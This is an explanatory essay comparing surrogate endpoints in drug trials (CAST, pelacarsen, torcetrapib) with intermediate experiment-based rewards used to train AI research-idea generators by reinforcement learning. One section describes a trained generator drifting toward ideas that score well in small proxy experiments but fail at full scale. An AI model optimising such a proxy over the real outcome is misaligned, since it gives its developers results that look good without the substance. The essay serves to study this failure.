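# Surrogate endpoints in medicine as a lesson for intermediate research rewards

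## Surrogate endpoints and intermediate rewards

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in a medical trial in place of the outcome researchers care about, because it is quicker or cheaper to get. A trial that counts deaths needs thousands of patients and several years, while a blood test can show a change within weeks. So a trial of a heart drug may report cholesterol levels instead of heart attacks, and a trial of a cancer drug may report how much tumours shrank. The US Food and Drug Administration, which decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, routinely accepts surrogates. Its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* reports that 45 percent of the new drugs it approved between 2010 and 2012 were approved on the basis of a surrogate.

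Substituting a surrogate endpoint for the outcome that matters to patients sometimes fails. Some drugs that improved a surrogate did nothing for patients, and others killed them. Developers of AI systems that propose research ideas now face a similar problem. They have begun to train these systems on the results of small, quick experiments because they can't wait to see how every idea turns out. Doctors and statisticians have already spent several decades working out when such a substitution holds.

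### Outcomes, biomarkers and surrogates

The final outcome is the result the work is meant to achieve. In medicine, the usual definition is that a clinically meaningful endpoint directly measures "how a patient feels, functions or survives". This wording comes from Robert Temple, an FDA physician, and is quoted in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996). Death, going blind and needing a ventilator all qualify. Fleming and DeMets add that the patient should be aware of the event and want to avoid it, which rules out high cholesterol because patients can't feel it.

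Cholesterol is a biomarker, a characteristic of the body that doctors measure as a sign of a biological process or a response to treatment. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) states in its glossary that a biomarker does not measure how a person feels, functions or survives. Most biomarkers are used for tasks such as diagnosing a disease or identifying the patients most at risk. A biomarker becomes a surrogate endpoint when investigators use it to judge a treatment, because they are then predicting that the treatment's effect on the biomarker will be matched by a corresponding effect on the patient. The glossary grades surrogates by the strength of the evidence for that prediction, from "candidate" through "reasonably likely" to "validated".

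An early measurement can also be valuable in itself. The glossary's term for this is an intermediate clinical endpoint, and one of its examples is exercise tolerance in heart failure, because a patient who can walk further benefits even if she lives no longer. Early results in AI research seldom have this kind of value. A slightly lower error in a tiny language model, for example, is valuable almost entirely for what it predicts.

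Investigators run randomised trials to find out whether a treatment changes a surrogate or a final outcome. They randomly assign patients to the treatment or to a comparison, often a placebo (a dummy version of the drug), and where possible keep both patients and staff from knowing who got which. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so if the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, investigators can attribute the difference to the treatment.

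A trial of pelacarsen that reported in November 2026 measured both a surrogate and the final outcome. Pelacarsen is an injected drug that reduces the body's production of lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), a fatty particle in the blood. People with the highest levels are two to four times as likely to have a heart attack as people with the lowest, according to KSL's *A promising drug for an inherited heart risk flops, stunning doctors*. The American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) describes a seven-year study of more than 8,300 adults with cardiovascular disease in 42 countries, in which the drug lowered Lp(a) by an average of 78%. The final outcome combined cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks, strokes and urgent procedures to open blocked arteries. Over a median of 4.7 years, 12.3% of patients on pelacarsen had one of these events, compared with 12.1% on placebo, as HealthDay's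 *AHA* (2026) reports. Lp(a) was already much lower in the pelacarsen group at twelve months, years before the trial found that the drug had not reduced cardiovascular events.

### Why final outcomes need such large trials

Much of the expense is plain arithmetic. Take an event that strikes 12% of untreated patients during a trial, about the rate in the pelacarsen study, and suppose that a drug cuts this by a fifth, to 9.6%. Trial designers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. With those settings the number of patients in each group has to be about

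$$n = 10.5 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two event rates and the 10.5 comes from the chosen error rates. That works out at roughly 3,500 per group, or 7,000 patients in all. For a laboratory measurement the corresponding formula is

$$n = 2 \times 10.5 \times \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\delta$ is the change that the drug produces and $\sigma$ is the ordinary spread between patients. A drug that shifts the measurement by one full $\sigma$ needs 21 patients per group. (Real trials of this kind are bigger, since investigators also want to compare doses and look for side effects. The earlier pelacarsen trial, which measured Lp(a), enrolled 286.)

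The gap also exists because many things besides the drug affect whether a person has a stroke. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming (2020) point out in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that this dilutes the effect a trial can expect to see, so the trial needs more patients. The effect is diluted less when the trial measures something closer to where the drug acts.

Prevention trials need even more participants, because most people in them would have stayed well anyway. Fleming and DeMets describe a trial of finasteride, a drug that researchers hoped would prevent prostate cancer. To detect a reduction in symptomatic disease or in deaths, the investigators might have needed more than 50,000 men. They instead counted cancers found by biopsy, which cut the number threefold. They still planned seven years of follow-up, so a surrogate can make a trial much smaller without making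 it quick.

Researchers usually use a surrogate to save money or time. The FDA also mentions cases where a trial of the clinical outcome would be unethical. *Utilizing surrogate endpoints in clinical research* adds cases where the outcome is rare, such as vaccine trials, in which investigators may measure antibodies instead of waiting for enough people to catch the disease.

### Idea generators and their rewards

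An idea generator is an AI model, here a large language model, that proposes research ideas or hypotheses. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave such models the code for an existing method of training AI systems and asked for ways to improve it. One model suggested that a system learning from several attempts at the same question should get a bonus for attempts that differ from one another, so that it explores more approaches. Separate software, called the automated executor, turned each suggestion into code, ran the experiment and returned a score.

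Reinforcement learning can train a model on scores of this sort. The model writes a batch of answers, some procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward is the only information the algorithm has about an answer's quality. GRPO, the algorithm that Si and colleagues used, compares each reward with the batch average. Suppose four ideas score 0.60, 0.48, 0.44 and 0, the last because its code crashed. The average is 0.38, so the update favours the first three and discourages the fourth. If the existing method already scores 0.48, the update still favours the idea that scored 0.44, even though it performs worse than the existing method.

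An intermediate reward is based on an early signal, before anyone knows the final outcome. When that signal comes from running the proposed experiment, as it did for Si and colleagues, the reward is called an execution reward.

The final outcome for a research idea is whether it holds up in the setting it was meant for, and this is hard to use as a reward. It arrives late, because a proposal for training large models can be shown to work only when somebody trains a large model with it. It is also rare, since few proposals get that far, which is a particular problem for an algorithm like GRPO. If every idea in a batch scores zero, none is above average and the algorithm has nothing to learn from.

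Even small experiments become expensive at the volume that reinforcement learning needs. In one of their two tasks, Si and colleagues had the model write 128 ideas at a time, and each idea needed eight GPUs (the processors that AI training runs on) for 25 minutes. One batch therefore needed 1,024 GPUs at once and up to about 430 GPU-hours, and training takes many batches. The language model in each experiment had only 124 million parameters, while GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has about 1,400 times as many.

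The comparison with medicine then runs as follows.

| In a drug trial | In training an idea generator |
|---|---|
| Drug | Research idea |
| Surrogate endpoint, such as a blood test | Early experimental result |
| Survival, or how the patient feels and functions | A result that holds at full scale or in use |
| Drug developer | Training process |

The last row is the weakest comparison. A drug company employs people who can question a blood test result that looks too good, whereas the training process is an algorithm that adjusts the model to whatever numbers it gets. The stakes also differ, at least for now, because a bad research idea mostly wastes computing time.

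### From cheap signals to decisive ones

Research offers a whole series of early signals, and they get slower and costlier as they get closer to the final outcome.

The easiest intermediate reward to obtain is judged promise, in which an expert or another language model reads the proposal and rates it without running an experiment. Si and colleagues cite two earlier studies from their own group in which ideas from language models often convinced reviewers but proved ineffective when human researchers carried them out.

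The next hurdle is getting the code to run. For each idea, Si and colleagues' executor generates ten candidate code changes in parallel, tries up to twice to repair any that do not fit the existing program, and submits the first that fits. The experiment then has to finish without crashing. Success depends on the model writing the code as well as on the idea. When Claude-4.5-Sonnet wrote the code for its own ideas on one task, 84% of them ran to completion. When GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas, 42% did. An idea that fails at this stage may therefore still be good, and passing shows only that the idea could be implemented.

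A small experiment gives the first evidence of whether an idea works. One of Si and colleagues' tasks measured how well a small model answered mathematics questions after training. The other used a 124-million-parameter model and came from a public contest to reach a fixed level of error on unseen text in the shortest time. Timing every idea would have made run lengths vary widely, so the researchers gave each run 25 minutes and scored the idea by one divided by the error it reached. This score was a surrogate for the result of an experiment that was itself a stand-in for something bigger.

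Replication means running the experiment again with different random starting conditions, different data, or different people. One good score may be luck or depend on some quirk of the setup. A repeat by the same people on the same data checks for luck but leaves most of the quirks in place, so replications vary considerably in what they can rule out.

The decisive signal is the result when someone uses the idea for its intended purpose at full scale. Si and colleagues did not test this, and they list as a limitation that the best ideas at small scale may bring no gain at a larger scale or on other datasets.

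### Screening and replacing

People can use an early signal to screen, which means choosing what to test next, or to settle the question in place of the final test.

Surrogates serve different purposes in phase 2 and phase 3 drug trials. Phase 2 trials are fairly small, and Fleming and DeMets describe surrogates there as a way to find out whether a drug is biologically active and promising enough to justify a large trial. In the large phase 3 trials, a surrogate used as the main endpoint replaces the final outcome. DeMets and colleagues draw the same distinction between "proof-of-concept" trials and the "pivotal" trials on which approval is based.

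Pelacarsen's effect on Lp(a) was used to screen the drug before a larger trial measured patient outcomes. HCPLive's *Pelacarsen Misses Primary Endpoint in Lp(a)HORIZON Phase 3 Trial* (2026) reports that the drug reduced Lp(a) by up to 80% in a phase 2 trial of 286 patients, which supported the decision to go on to the outcome trial. That trial found no benefit, and Novartis, which was developing pelacarsen, dropped it. Blood pressure, by contrast, can replace the outcome measure. Many trials with a range of drugs have shown that lowering systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) lowers the risk of stroke, so the FDA accepts the pressure reading in place of a count of strokes.

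A misleading signal has different consequences in the two uses. If a surrogate used for screening lets through a useless drug, the developer pays for a large trial that fails. If it rejects a good drug, nobody may ever find out. When the surrogate has replaced the final test, a useless or harmful drug reaches patients, as happened with heart-rhythm drugs that doctors prescribed widely before the CAST trial measured deaths.

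An AI laboratory that runs a thousand small experiments and tries the best five ideas on a large model is using the small experiments as a screen. If it adopts a method based on the small experiment alone, it is using that experiment as a replacement for the large test. When the laboratory trains an idea generator on small-experiment scores, those scores can serve both purposes at once. Suppose engineers test the trained generator's best ideas at full scale before anybody relies on them. The small experiments only screened those ideas, but they replaced the full-scale test in training, because the algorithm had already adjusted the generator based on their scores. Unless somebody feeds the full-scale results back into training, the generator will keep proposing the kinds of ideas that do well in small experiments, including those that have since failed in large ones.

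## How arrhythmia drugs raised mortality in the CAST trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats help people live longer after a heart attack. When the trial began in 1987, American doctors were already prescribing two of its three drugs, based on evidence from a surrogate endpoint, the reduction in extra heartbeats. Less than two years later, the organisers withdrew both drugs from the trial because patients taking them were dying at more than twice the rate of patients on placebo.

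### Why doctors expected the drugs to save lives

A heart attack, or myocardial infarction, kills part of the heart muscle by cutting off its blood supply. Many survivors then have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, before the next regular beat is due. Patients often don't feel these beats, so doctors look for them with a Holter monitor, a portable recorder of the heart's electrical activity.

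*The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, puts the death rate of heart attack survivors who have more extra heartbeats at four times that of other survivors. Many of these deaths are sudden. The ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* reports that 8 to 15 percent of patients who recover from a heart attack die within a year, about half of them suddenly and presumably from an arrhythmia, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm. In the deadliest kind, ventricular fibrillation, the ventricles quiver instead of pumping.

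CDEK's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)* reports that epidemiological studies had indicated that extra beats added to the risk of sudden death independently of heart damage, so the beats did not seem to be merely a marker of the most damaged hearts. Researchers also had evidence that a badly timed extra beat can set off fibrillation, and that encainide, flecainide and moricizine get rid of extra beats. They inferred that patients who took these drugs should die less often, but they had no evidence for that conclusion.

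They also had some evidence against the conclusion. Beta-blockers, which slow the heart, had reduced deaths after heart attacks, but no trial of any other antiarrhythmic drug had shown a significant benefit, and several had not shown even a trend toward fewer deaths. *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*, from Testing Treatments, describes a 1983 review that found no sign of lower death rates in the accumulated trials. They had decent reasons to discount this evidence. Most of the trials were small and had not selected patients with frequent extra beats, and the investigators may have picked the wrong drugs or doses. The success of beta-blockers didn't settle the matter either, since they affect the heart in many other ways.

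Meanwhile, two of the drugs had reached the market, while moricizine was still awaiting approval. The FDA approved flecainide (sold as Tambocor) in 1985 and encainide (Enkaid) in December 1986, according to the trade report Pink Sheet's *BRISTOL-MYERS' ENKAID, RIKER's TAMBOCOR WILL BE INDICATED ONLY FOR LIFE-THREATENING ARRHYTHMIAS*. Both approvals covered life-threatening arrhythmias and milder ones that caused symptoms. Doctors wrote 586,000 prescriptions for the two drugs in 1987 and 790,000 in 1988, and by April 1989 about 200,000 people were taking one or the other. Robert Temple of the FDA said that month that only a small portion of this use was for life-threatening arrhythmias.

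Marketing had helped spread the use of the two drugs. Pink Sheet later covered a congressional hearing that revealed FDA memos about a brochure Bristol-Myers's sales staff used to promote encainide. One FDA medical officer had called the brochure "totally unbalanced and unacceptable". Temple testified that the agency had trouble restraining the promotion of the drugs for milder arrhythmias because it had approved them for that use.

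### Enrolling only patients whose extra beats had gone

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, first paid for a pilot study. Investigators randomly assigned 502 patients with recent heart attacks to encainide, flecainide, moricizine, the antidepressant imipramine or a placebo, and followed them for a year. They counted a treatment as effective if it removed at least 70% of a patient's extra beats and 90% of the runs of consecutive extra beats. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (2010) gives the success rates as 83% for flecainide, 70% for encainide, 66% for moricizine, 52% for imipramine and 37% for placebo. The placebo rate was high because extra beats also became less frequent in that group within the first few weeks. Side effects were less common on encainide and flecainide than on placebo.

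The pilot had about 100 patients in each group, far too few to compare death rates. The investigators concluded from it that a large trial was feasible, and they dropped imipramine.

The CAST investigators planned to enrol 4,400 patients at 27 centres. Each patient had suffered a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra ventricular beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. They excluded people whose arrhythmias made them faint or who had long, fast runs of ventricular beats.

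Patients enrolled in two stages. In the first, called titration, doctors gave each patient one or more of the three drugs in random order and checked the effect with a Holter monitor. This stage was open-label, so everybody knew what the patient was taking. If a drug removed at least 80% of the extra beats, the patient could go on to the second stage, in which the investigators randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a matching placebo. Patients who couldn't tolerate the drugs, or whose arrhythmias got worse, went no further. By 30 March 1989, according to the CAST investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered titration and 1,727 of them (75%) had gone on to randomisation.

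The drugs had therefore suppressed arrhythmias in every patient in the comparison, including those who then received placebo. This design favoured the hypothesis that suppression would save lives. If the investigators had randomised everybody, a disappointing result might have come from patients whose arrhythmias the drugs had failed to suppress. An idea generator's reward could be tested similarly by taking ideas that had all done well in the small experiment, adopting a random half at full scale, and checking whether that half did better than the existing method.

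This design made it impossible to measure the harm the drugs did during titration. Patients who died in those first weeks were never randomised, and there was no placebo group to show how many would have died anyway. DeMets and Friedman report that deaths in this period appeared higher than expected.

### What the investigators expected to find

The statistical plan shows how confident the CAST investigators were that the drugs would help. They assumed that 11% of patients would die suddenly over three years and designed the trial to have a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in those deaths. They proposed a one-sided test at the 5% level, which can detect only benefit. An ordinary two-sided test at 5% allows a 2.5% chance of falsely finding benefit and a 2.5% chance of falsely finding harm. The one-sided plan assigned the whole 5% to benefit, so the drugs could have passed with a difference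 of about 1.64 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96.

DeMets and Friedman give the reasons for this plan. Demonstrating harm was not the trial's main objective, and a monitoring board was unlikely to let a trial run until the evidence of harm was that strong. (The board is a group of outside experts who look at the results while a trial is still going on and can recommend stopping it.)

CAST's board disagreed when it first met in March 1987, before any patient had enrolled. Its members wanted the same strength of evidence for benefit whether the investigators called the test one-sided or two-sided, so they recommended the 2.5% level. This cut the chance of detecting the hoped-for reduction from 90% to about 85%. They also set a matching boundary for harm, but made it advisory so that they would not have to wait for the results to cross it. DeMets and Friedman say nobody expected it to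 play a role.

The board first looked at deaths in September 1988. Its members had chosen to see the groups under code, as Drug X and Drug Y. Sudden deaths numbered 3 among 576 patients on X and 19 among 571 on Y. Anyone who believed the hypothesis could have assumed that X was the drug and that it was working very well. The board judged that 22 deaths, about 5% of the number expected by the end of the trial, were too few to act on. It kept the codes sealed and planned to meet again in six months.

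X was the placebo. The difference had already crossed the boundary for harm, but reports from the clinics were running late. When DeMets and Friedman added the deaths that had occurred by then but were not yet in the database, the count became 10 against 22, which was still worrying but inside the boundary. If the board had stopped the trial in September, its evidence would have weakened as the missing reports came in.

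By January 1989 the gap had widened, and the trial's coordinating centre alerted the institute. The board unsealed the codes in March, then asked staff to verify them and to search the clinics for unreported deaths. These checks confirmed the results. In April, when only about 15% of the expected events had been recorded, the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. Thomas Bigger, who chaired the trial's steering committee, told reporters he was "truly stunned and shocked", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *2 Heart Drugs Are Withdrawn After Death Rate Rises*.

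### The deaths

The interim report covered 730 patients on encainide or flecainide and 725 on matching placebos, followed for an average of ten months. The drug group had a combined 33 nonfatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, compared with 9 in the placebo group, a relative risk of 3.6 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 8.5). There were 56 deaths from all causes in the drug group and 22 in the placebo group.

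The final report in 1991 added late information and a few more patients. DeMets and Friedman reproduce its counts. The percentages are added here.

| Deaths and cardiac arrests | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| From arrhythmia | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) |
| From other heart causes | 17 (2.3%) | 5 (0.7%) |
| From causes outside the heart | 3 (0.4%) | 5 (0.7%) |
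| All | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The relative risk for the bottom row is

$$\frac{63/755}{26/743} = \frac{0.0834}{0.0350} \approx 2.4$$

and the difference between the two rates is 0.0484, so there was one extra death for about every $1/0.0484 \approx 21$ patients treated. For arrhythmic deaths alone the relative risk is about 2.6. If the drugs had cut those deaths by the 30% that the investigators hoped for, there would have been about 11 among the 755 patients, and there were 43.

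NEJM Journal Watch, like most accounts, describes all 63 patients on the drugs and 26 on placebo as having died. The detailed table in DeMets and Friedman shows that these totals include seven people on the drugs and one on placebo whom doctors revived after a cardiac arrest. Excluding them leaves 56 and 25 deaths, a relative risk of 2.2, and one extra death for about every 25 patients given the drugs, so the conclusion is the same.

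A doctor treating these patients would have had almost no chance of noticing that the drugs were raising mortality. Among 21 patients like those in CAST, one would expect about 0.7 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.8 with them, and a death soon after a heart attack is not surprising. Non-fatal problems gave no warning either, because fainting, heart failure and non-fatal arrhythmias were about equally common in the two groups. In the pilot study, 19% of the patients on placebo died, had an episode of heart failure or had a worsened arrhythmia within the year, which a doctor could have blamed on drug toxicity had they been taking a drug. Pratt and Moye (1990) note in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that the manufacturers' databases covered more than 3,000 patients on the two drugs and contained no indication of the danger.

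Estimates of how many people the drugs killed outside the trial vary widely. Applying CAST's excess risk to all 200,000 users gives about 9,700 deaths in ten months, but many users had other rhythm problems and may have faced a different risk. The chairman of the congressional hearing cited a figure of up to 3,000 deaths, based on an informal survey of cardiologists. *Testing Treatments* repeats an estimate that antiarrhythmic drugs in general killed tens of thousands of people a year in the United States.

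Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, tried to check the larger claims against national statistics. Coronary death rates fell in a straight line from 1982 to 1991. The decline did not slow while sales of the drugs rose, or speed up when sales fell by 75% after CAST. They concluded that the data easily excluded 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year. This is decent evidence against a huge death toll from the new drugs. But they also found that total sales of this broad class of drugs had not grown, so the new drugs had largely displaced older ones. If the older drugs were about as dangerous, switching between them would have changed national death rates very little. Figures of this kind could also easily miss 3,000 deaths.

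### Moricizine and the first two weeks

The board let the moricizine part of the trial continue. Moricizine suppressed extra beats less well than the other two drugs, so fewer patients had been randomised to it or its placebo. The few deaths so far had been slightly less common with the drug than with placebo. The investigators redesigned this part as CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that they wanted patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias, so they required a heart attack 4 to 90 days earlier and a heart that pumped more weakly. They also allowed a higher dose.

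The most useful change in CAST-II was to add a placebo group to the first two weeks, when patients first tried the drug. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) gives the enrolment as 1,325. In those two weeks, 17 of the 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 not taking it. The original CAST design would have hidden this difference, because these events would have happened before randomisation.

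Among patients who went on to the long-term phase, there were 49 arrhythmic deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce. The board calculated that the trial had less than a 10% chance of showing a benefit, and in July 1991 it recommended stopping. The long-term results are much weaker evidence of harm for moricizine than for encainide and flecainide, and the evidence against moricizine comes mainly from the start of treatment.

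### How the drugs could have caused fatal rhythms

A heart muscle cell fires when sodium ions rush in through channels in its membrane. This triggers the neighbouring cells, and a wave of activity spreads through the heart. All three CAST drugs block these channels. They remove extra beats because a stray cell with fewer available channels has more trouble starting a beat of its own, but they also slow the wave. *Flecainide toxicity with pill-in-pocket approach from accidental overdose* states that flecainide leaves the channel exceptionally slowly, which delays the channel's recovery and makes each beat take longer to spread through the ventricles.

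In a healthy heart, the electrical wave dies out after each beat because the muscle around it has just fired and cannot fire again yet. In a damaged heart, the wave may pass down one side of an injured patch and come back up the other. If it travels slowly enough, the muscle where it started has recovered by the time it returns, and the wave goes round again. Cardiologists call this re-entry, and it can drive the ventricles so fast that they begin to fibrillate. Because the drug slows conduction, it changes the risk of death separately from its effect on the number of extra beats.

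Experiments on dogs support part of this account. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* compares dogs in which researchers had just interrupted the heart's blood supply with dogs that had suffered a heart attack three days earlier. In the first group, flecainide provoked arrhythmias typically at 0.75 micromoles per litre, within the range doctors aim for in patients (0.5 to 1.7). These arrhythmias were generally fibrillation. In the second group, it took a concentration about twenty times as high to provoke arrhythmias. This suggests that the drug is most dangerous during ischaemia, when living muscle is short of blood.

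The CAST data contain a hint that the drugs interact with ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. In *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide*, Akiyama, Pawitan and colleagues compared patients whose heart attack had left a Q wave, a mark on the electrocardiogram that usually goes with more extensive damage, with those whose had not. Among patients with a Q wave, 7.8% of those on the drugs and 4.6% of those on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest, a relative risk of 1.7. Without a Q wave, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%, a relative risk of 8.7. Heart attacks without a Q wave tend to leave more living muscle that can run short of blood again, so *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* takes this result as evidence that the drugs interact with ischaemia and not with scar.

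The relative risk for patients without a Q wave probably rests on very few deaths in the placebo group. About a quarter of the patients who entered titration had no Q wave. If the same was true of the 743 patients on placebo, 1.0% of that subgroup is about two people, and one or two more deaths would have cut the relative risk sharply. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to both ischaemia and scar. It adds that further ischaemia was likely because only 19% of CAST patients had had a blocked artery reopened by a catheter procedure and only another 19% had had bypass surgery.

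The timing and causes of death fit the ischaemia account fairly well. Pratt and Moye found that the excess arrhythmic deaths were spread over the whole follow-up, as expected if the drugs became lethal whenever a patient's heart ran short of blood. Most deaths from other heart causes came from a new heart attack that left the heart unable to maintain the circulation (11 on the drugs, 3 on placebo). Still, the investigators wrote in 1991 that they did not know the mechanism. Randomisation establishes that the drugs killed people, but the evidence for the ischaemia account comes from animal experiments and post hoc comparisons.

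### How far the result reaches

The FDA responded by withdrawing its approval of the drugs for milder arrhythmias but keeping it for life-threatening ones. Bigger defended this decision by arguing that patients with life-threatening arrhythmias faced more risk from the arrhythmia than from the drug. That may be right, but CAST had excluded those patients. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, observed that the drugs were more likely to provoke arrhythmias in them and that the balance of risk and benefit was poorly defined for people with weak hearts.

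The harm found in the trial probably applies to any similar group of patients, even though the placebo group did unusually well. Only 3.9% of that group died within a year, partly because patients whose extra beats are easy to suppress have a better prognosis anyway. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial (1991)* examined whether this made the group unrepresentative. The features that predicted death among them, such as diabetes and a weakly pumping heart, were much the same as in earlier studies of heart attack survivors.

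Guidelines later extended the warning well beyond the heart attack survivors enrolled in CAST. They advised against flecainide and related drugs in most forms of structural heart disease, including thickened or enlarged hearts in people who had never had a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, accepts the warning for heart attack survivors with weak hearts but calls the wider extrapolation a major error of interpretation, because CAST enrolled none of these other patients. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, avoiding these drugs also carried risks, because doctors often turned instead to another class with serious toxicities.

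According to DeMets and Friedman, CAST proved that suppression of ventricular arrhythmias is not a valid surrogate for death. The trial does show that suppression doesn't guarantee longer life, which is enough to rule it out as a basis for approving drugs of this kind. It doesn't show that removing extra beats is itself harmful, because the drugs also slowed conduction. It also isn't evidence against surrogates with a better record, such as blood pressure. Only a trial that counts deaths can show whether some other drug could suppress extra beats and prolong life.

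## Harm through effects the surrogate does not measure

The CAST drugs probably killed patients by slowing the electrical wave through damaged hearts, an effect doctors could not detect by counting extra heartbeats. Other treatments have improved a surrogate while harming patients in ways the surrogate did not measure. Software that writes faster code has failed in a similar way.

### Four diagrams of failure

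Fleming and DeMets drew four diagrams to explain how a surrogate can mislead. In diagram A, the disease produces the surrogate and the final outcome separately, so a treatment can change the surrogate without changing the outcome. In B, the disease harms patients by several routes, and the treatment blocks only the one through the surrogate. In C, the treatment works by a route that bypasses the surrogate, so the surrogate may hardly change even if patients benefit. In D, the treatment also affects the outcome through a mechanism unrelated to the disease.

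Fleming and DeMets thought that unintended mechanisms, as in D, were usually the most plausible explanation when a surrogate failed. D, as drawn, is also the only one of the four that readily explains harm. Under A patients gain nothing, under B they gain less than doctors hoped, and under C doctors may overlook a real benefit. Fleming and DeMets called these unintended mechanisms insidious because researchers often neither anticipate nor recognise them. But their case rests on a series of failed surrogates, and they admitted that they could "only speculate" about why each one failed.

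One of their examples is a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis) of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, including diets, hormones and several kinds of drug. Cholesterol fell by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and total deaths rose by 1%. (These figures are consistent if about 70% of the deaths were coronary.) An average over such different treatments can't show what caused the other deaths. It also doesn't show that every way of lowering cholesterol is harmful, since a later trial of simvastatin, a statin, found 30% fewer deaths overall.

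### The direct effect

A simple equation separates the part of a treatment's effect that passes through the surrogate from the part that does not:

$$\text{total effect} = a \times b + d$$

Here $a$ is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, $b$ is how much a one-unit change in the surrogate changes the final outcome, and $d$ is the direct effect, meaning the treatment's effect on the outcome that does not pass through the surrogate. The equation assumes that the effects add and that $b$ is the same whatever changed the surrogate.

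Take an invented drug that lowers some blood marker by 30 units. Each unit prevents 0.2 deaths per 1,000 patients over five years, so the drug prevents 6 deaths by this route. It also causes fatal bleeding, which kills 9 patients per 1,000. In extra deaths per 1,000, the total is

$$30 \times (-0.2) + 9 = +3$$

A drug can improve a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse, which is called the surrogate paradox. The harm would also be very hard to detect. If 50 in 1,000 patients would die without the drug, the usual formula for comparing two event rates gives about 114,000 patients per group to detect a rise to 53.

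Now suppose doctors double the dose and the marker falls by 60 units, which prevents 12 deaths. If the bleeding still kills 9, the higher dose saves 3 lives per 1,000, and the dose with the better marker result is also the better dose. If the bleeding deaths double too, the higher dose causes 6 extra deaths and is worse than the lower one, despite its larger effect on the marker. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) draw this distinction for cancer drugs in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*. A surrogate can keep some predictive value when a lethal toxicity is independent of it, but a toxicity that grows in proportion to the benefit may cancel the benefit altogether. They also warn that estimating how much of a treatment's effect passes through the surrogate requires untestable assumptions.

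### Torcetrapib

Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raises HDL cholesterol by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. The drug looked promising because people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* reports the ILLUMINATE trial, which randomly assigned 15,067 patients to take the statin atorvastatin either alone or with torcetrapib. Neither patients nor staff knew who was getting torcetrapib.

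After a year, HDL cholesterol had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group (from 49 to 83 mg/dL, according to *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*), and LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, had fallen by 25%. The trial ended early, on 2 December 2006, because more patients were dying on torcetrapib than in the comparison group. Their death rate was 58% higher, and their rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher (95% confidence interval 9% to 44%). *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* (Williams, Murthy and colleagues, 2018) gives the absolute increases as 1.2 percentage points for cardiovascular events and 0.4 for deaths, over a median of 550 days. That is about one extra event per 83 patients treated and one extra death per 250.

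The leading suspected cause of torcetrapib's harm is a rise in aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain sodium and lose potassium. Systolic blood pressure rose by 5.4 mm Hg, and by 2.8 mm Hg in another trial, RADIANCE 1, described in *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*. Researchers have good evidence that this effect is unrelated to CETP. *High-Density Lipoprotein* notes that torcetrapib also raises blood pressure in rats, which don't make CETP, and *Emerging therapeutic strategies to enhance HDL function* describes the effect as specific to torcetrapib and not necessarily shared by other drugs in its class.

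It is much less clear that this effect explains the deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less. The investigators had expected the opposite, but the comparison wasn't randomised, so it can't rule out blood pressure as a cause. Barter, Rye and colleagues (2012), in *Relationship between atorvastatin dose and the harm caused by torcetrapib*, found harm only among patients on the lowest dose of atorvastatin, 10 mg, whose death rate was 2.7 times as high with torcetrapib as without it. Doctors had set the atorvastatin dose according to each patient's cholesterol, so the dose groups differed in other ways too. In an editorial on the trial, Rader judged that torcetrapib's off-target effects probably contributed to the cardiovascular harm, but he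 considered their role in the other deaths speculative.

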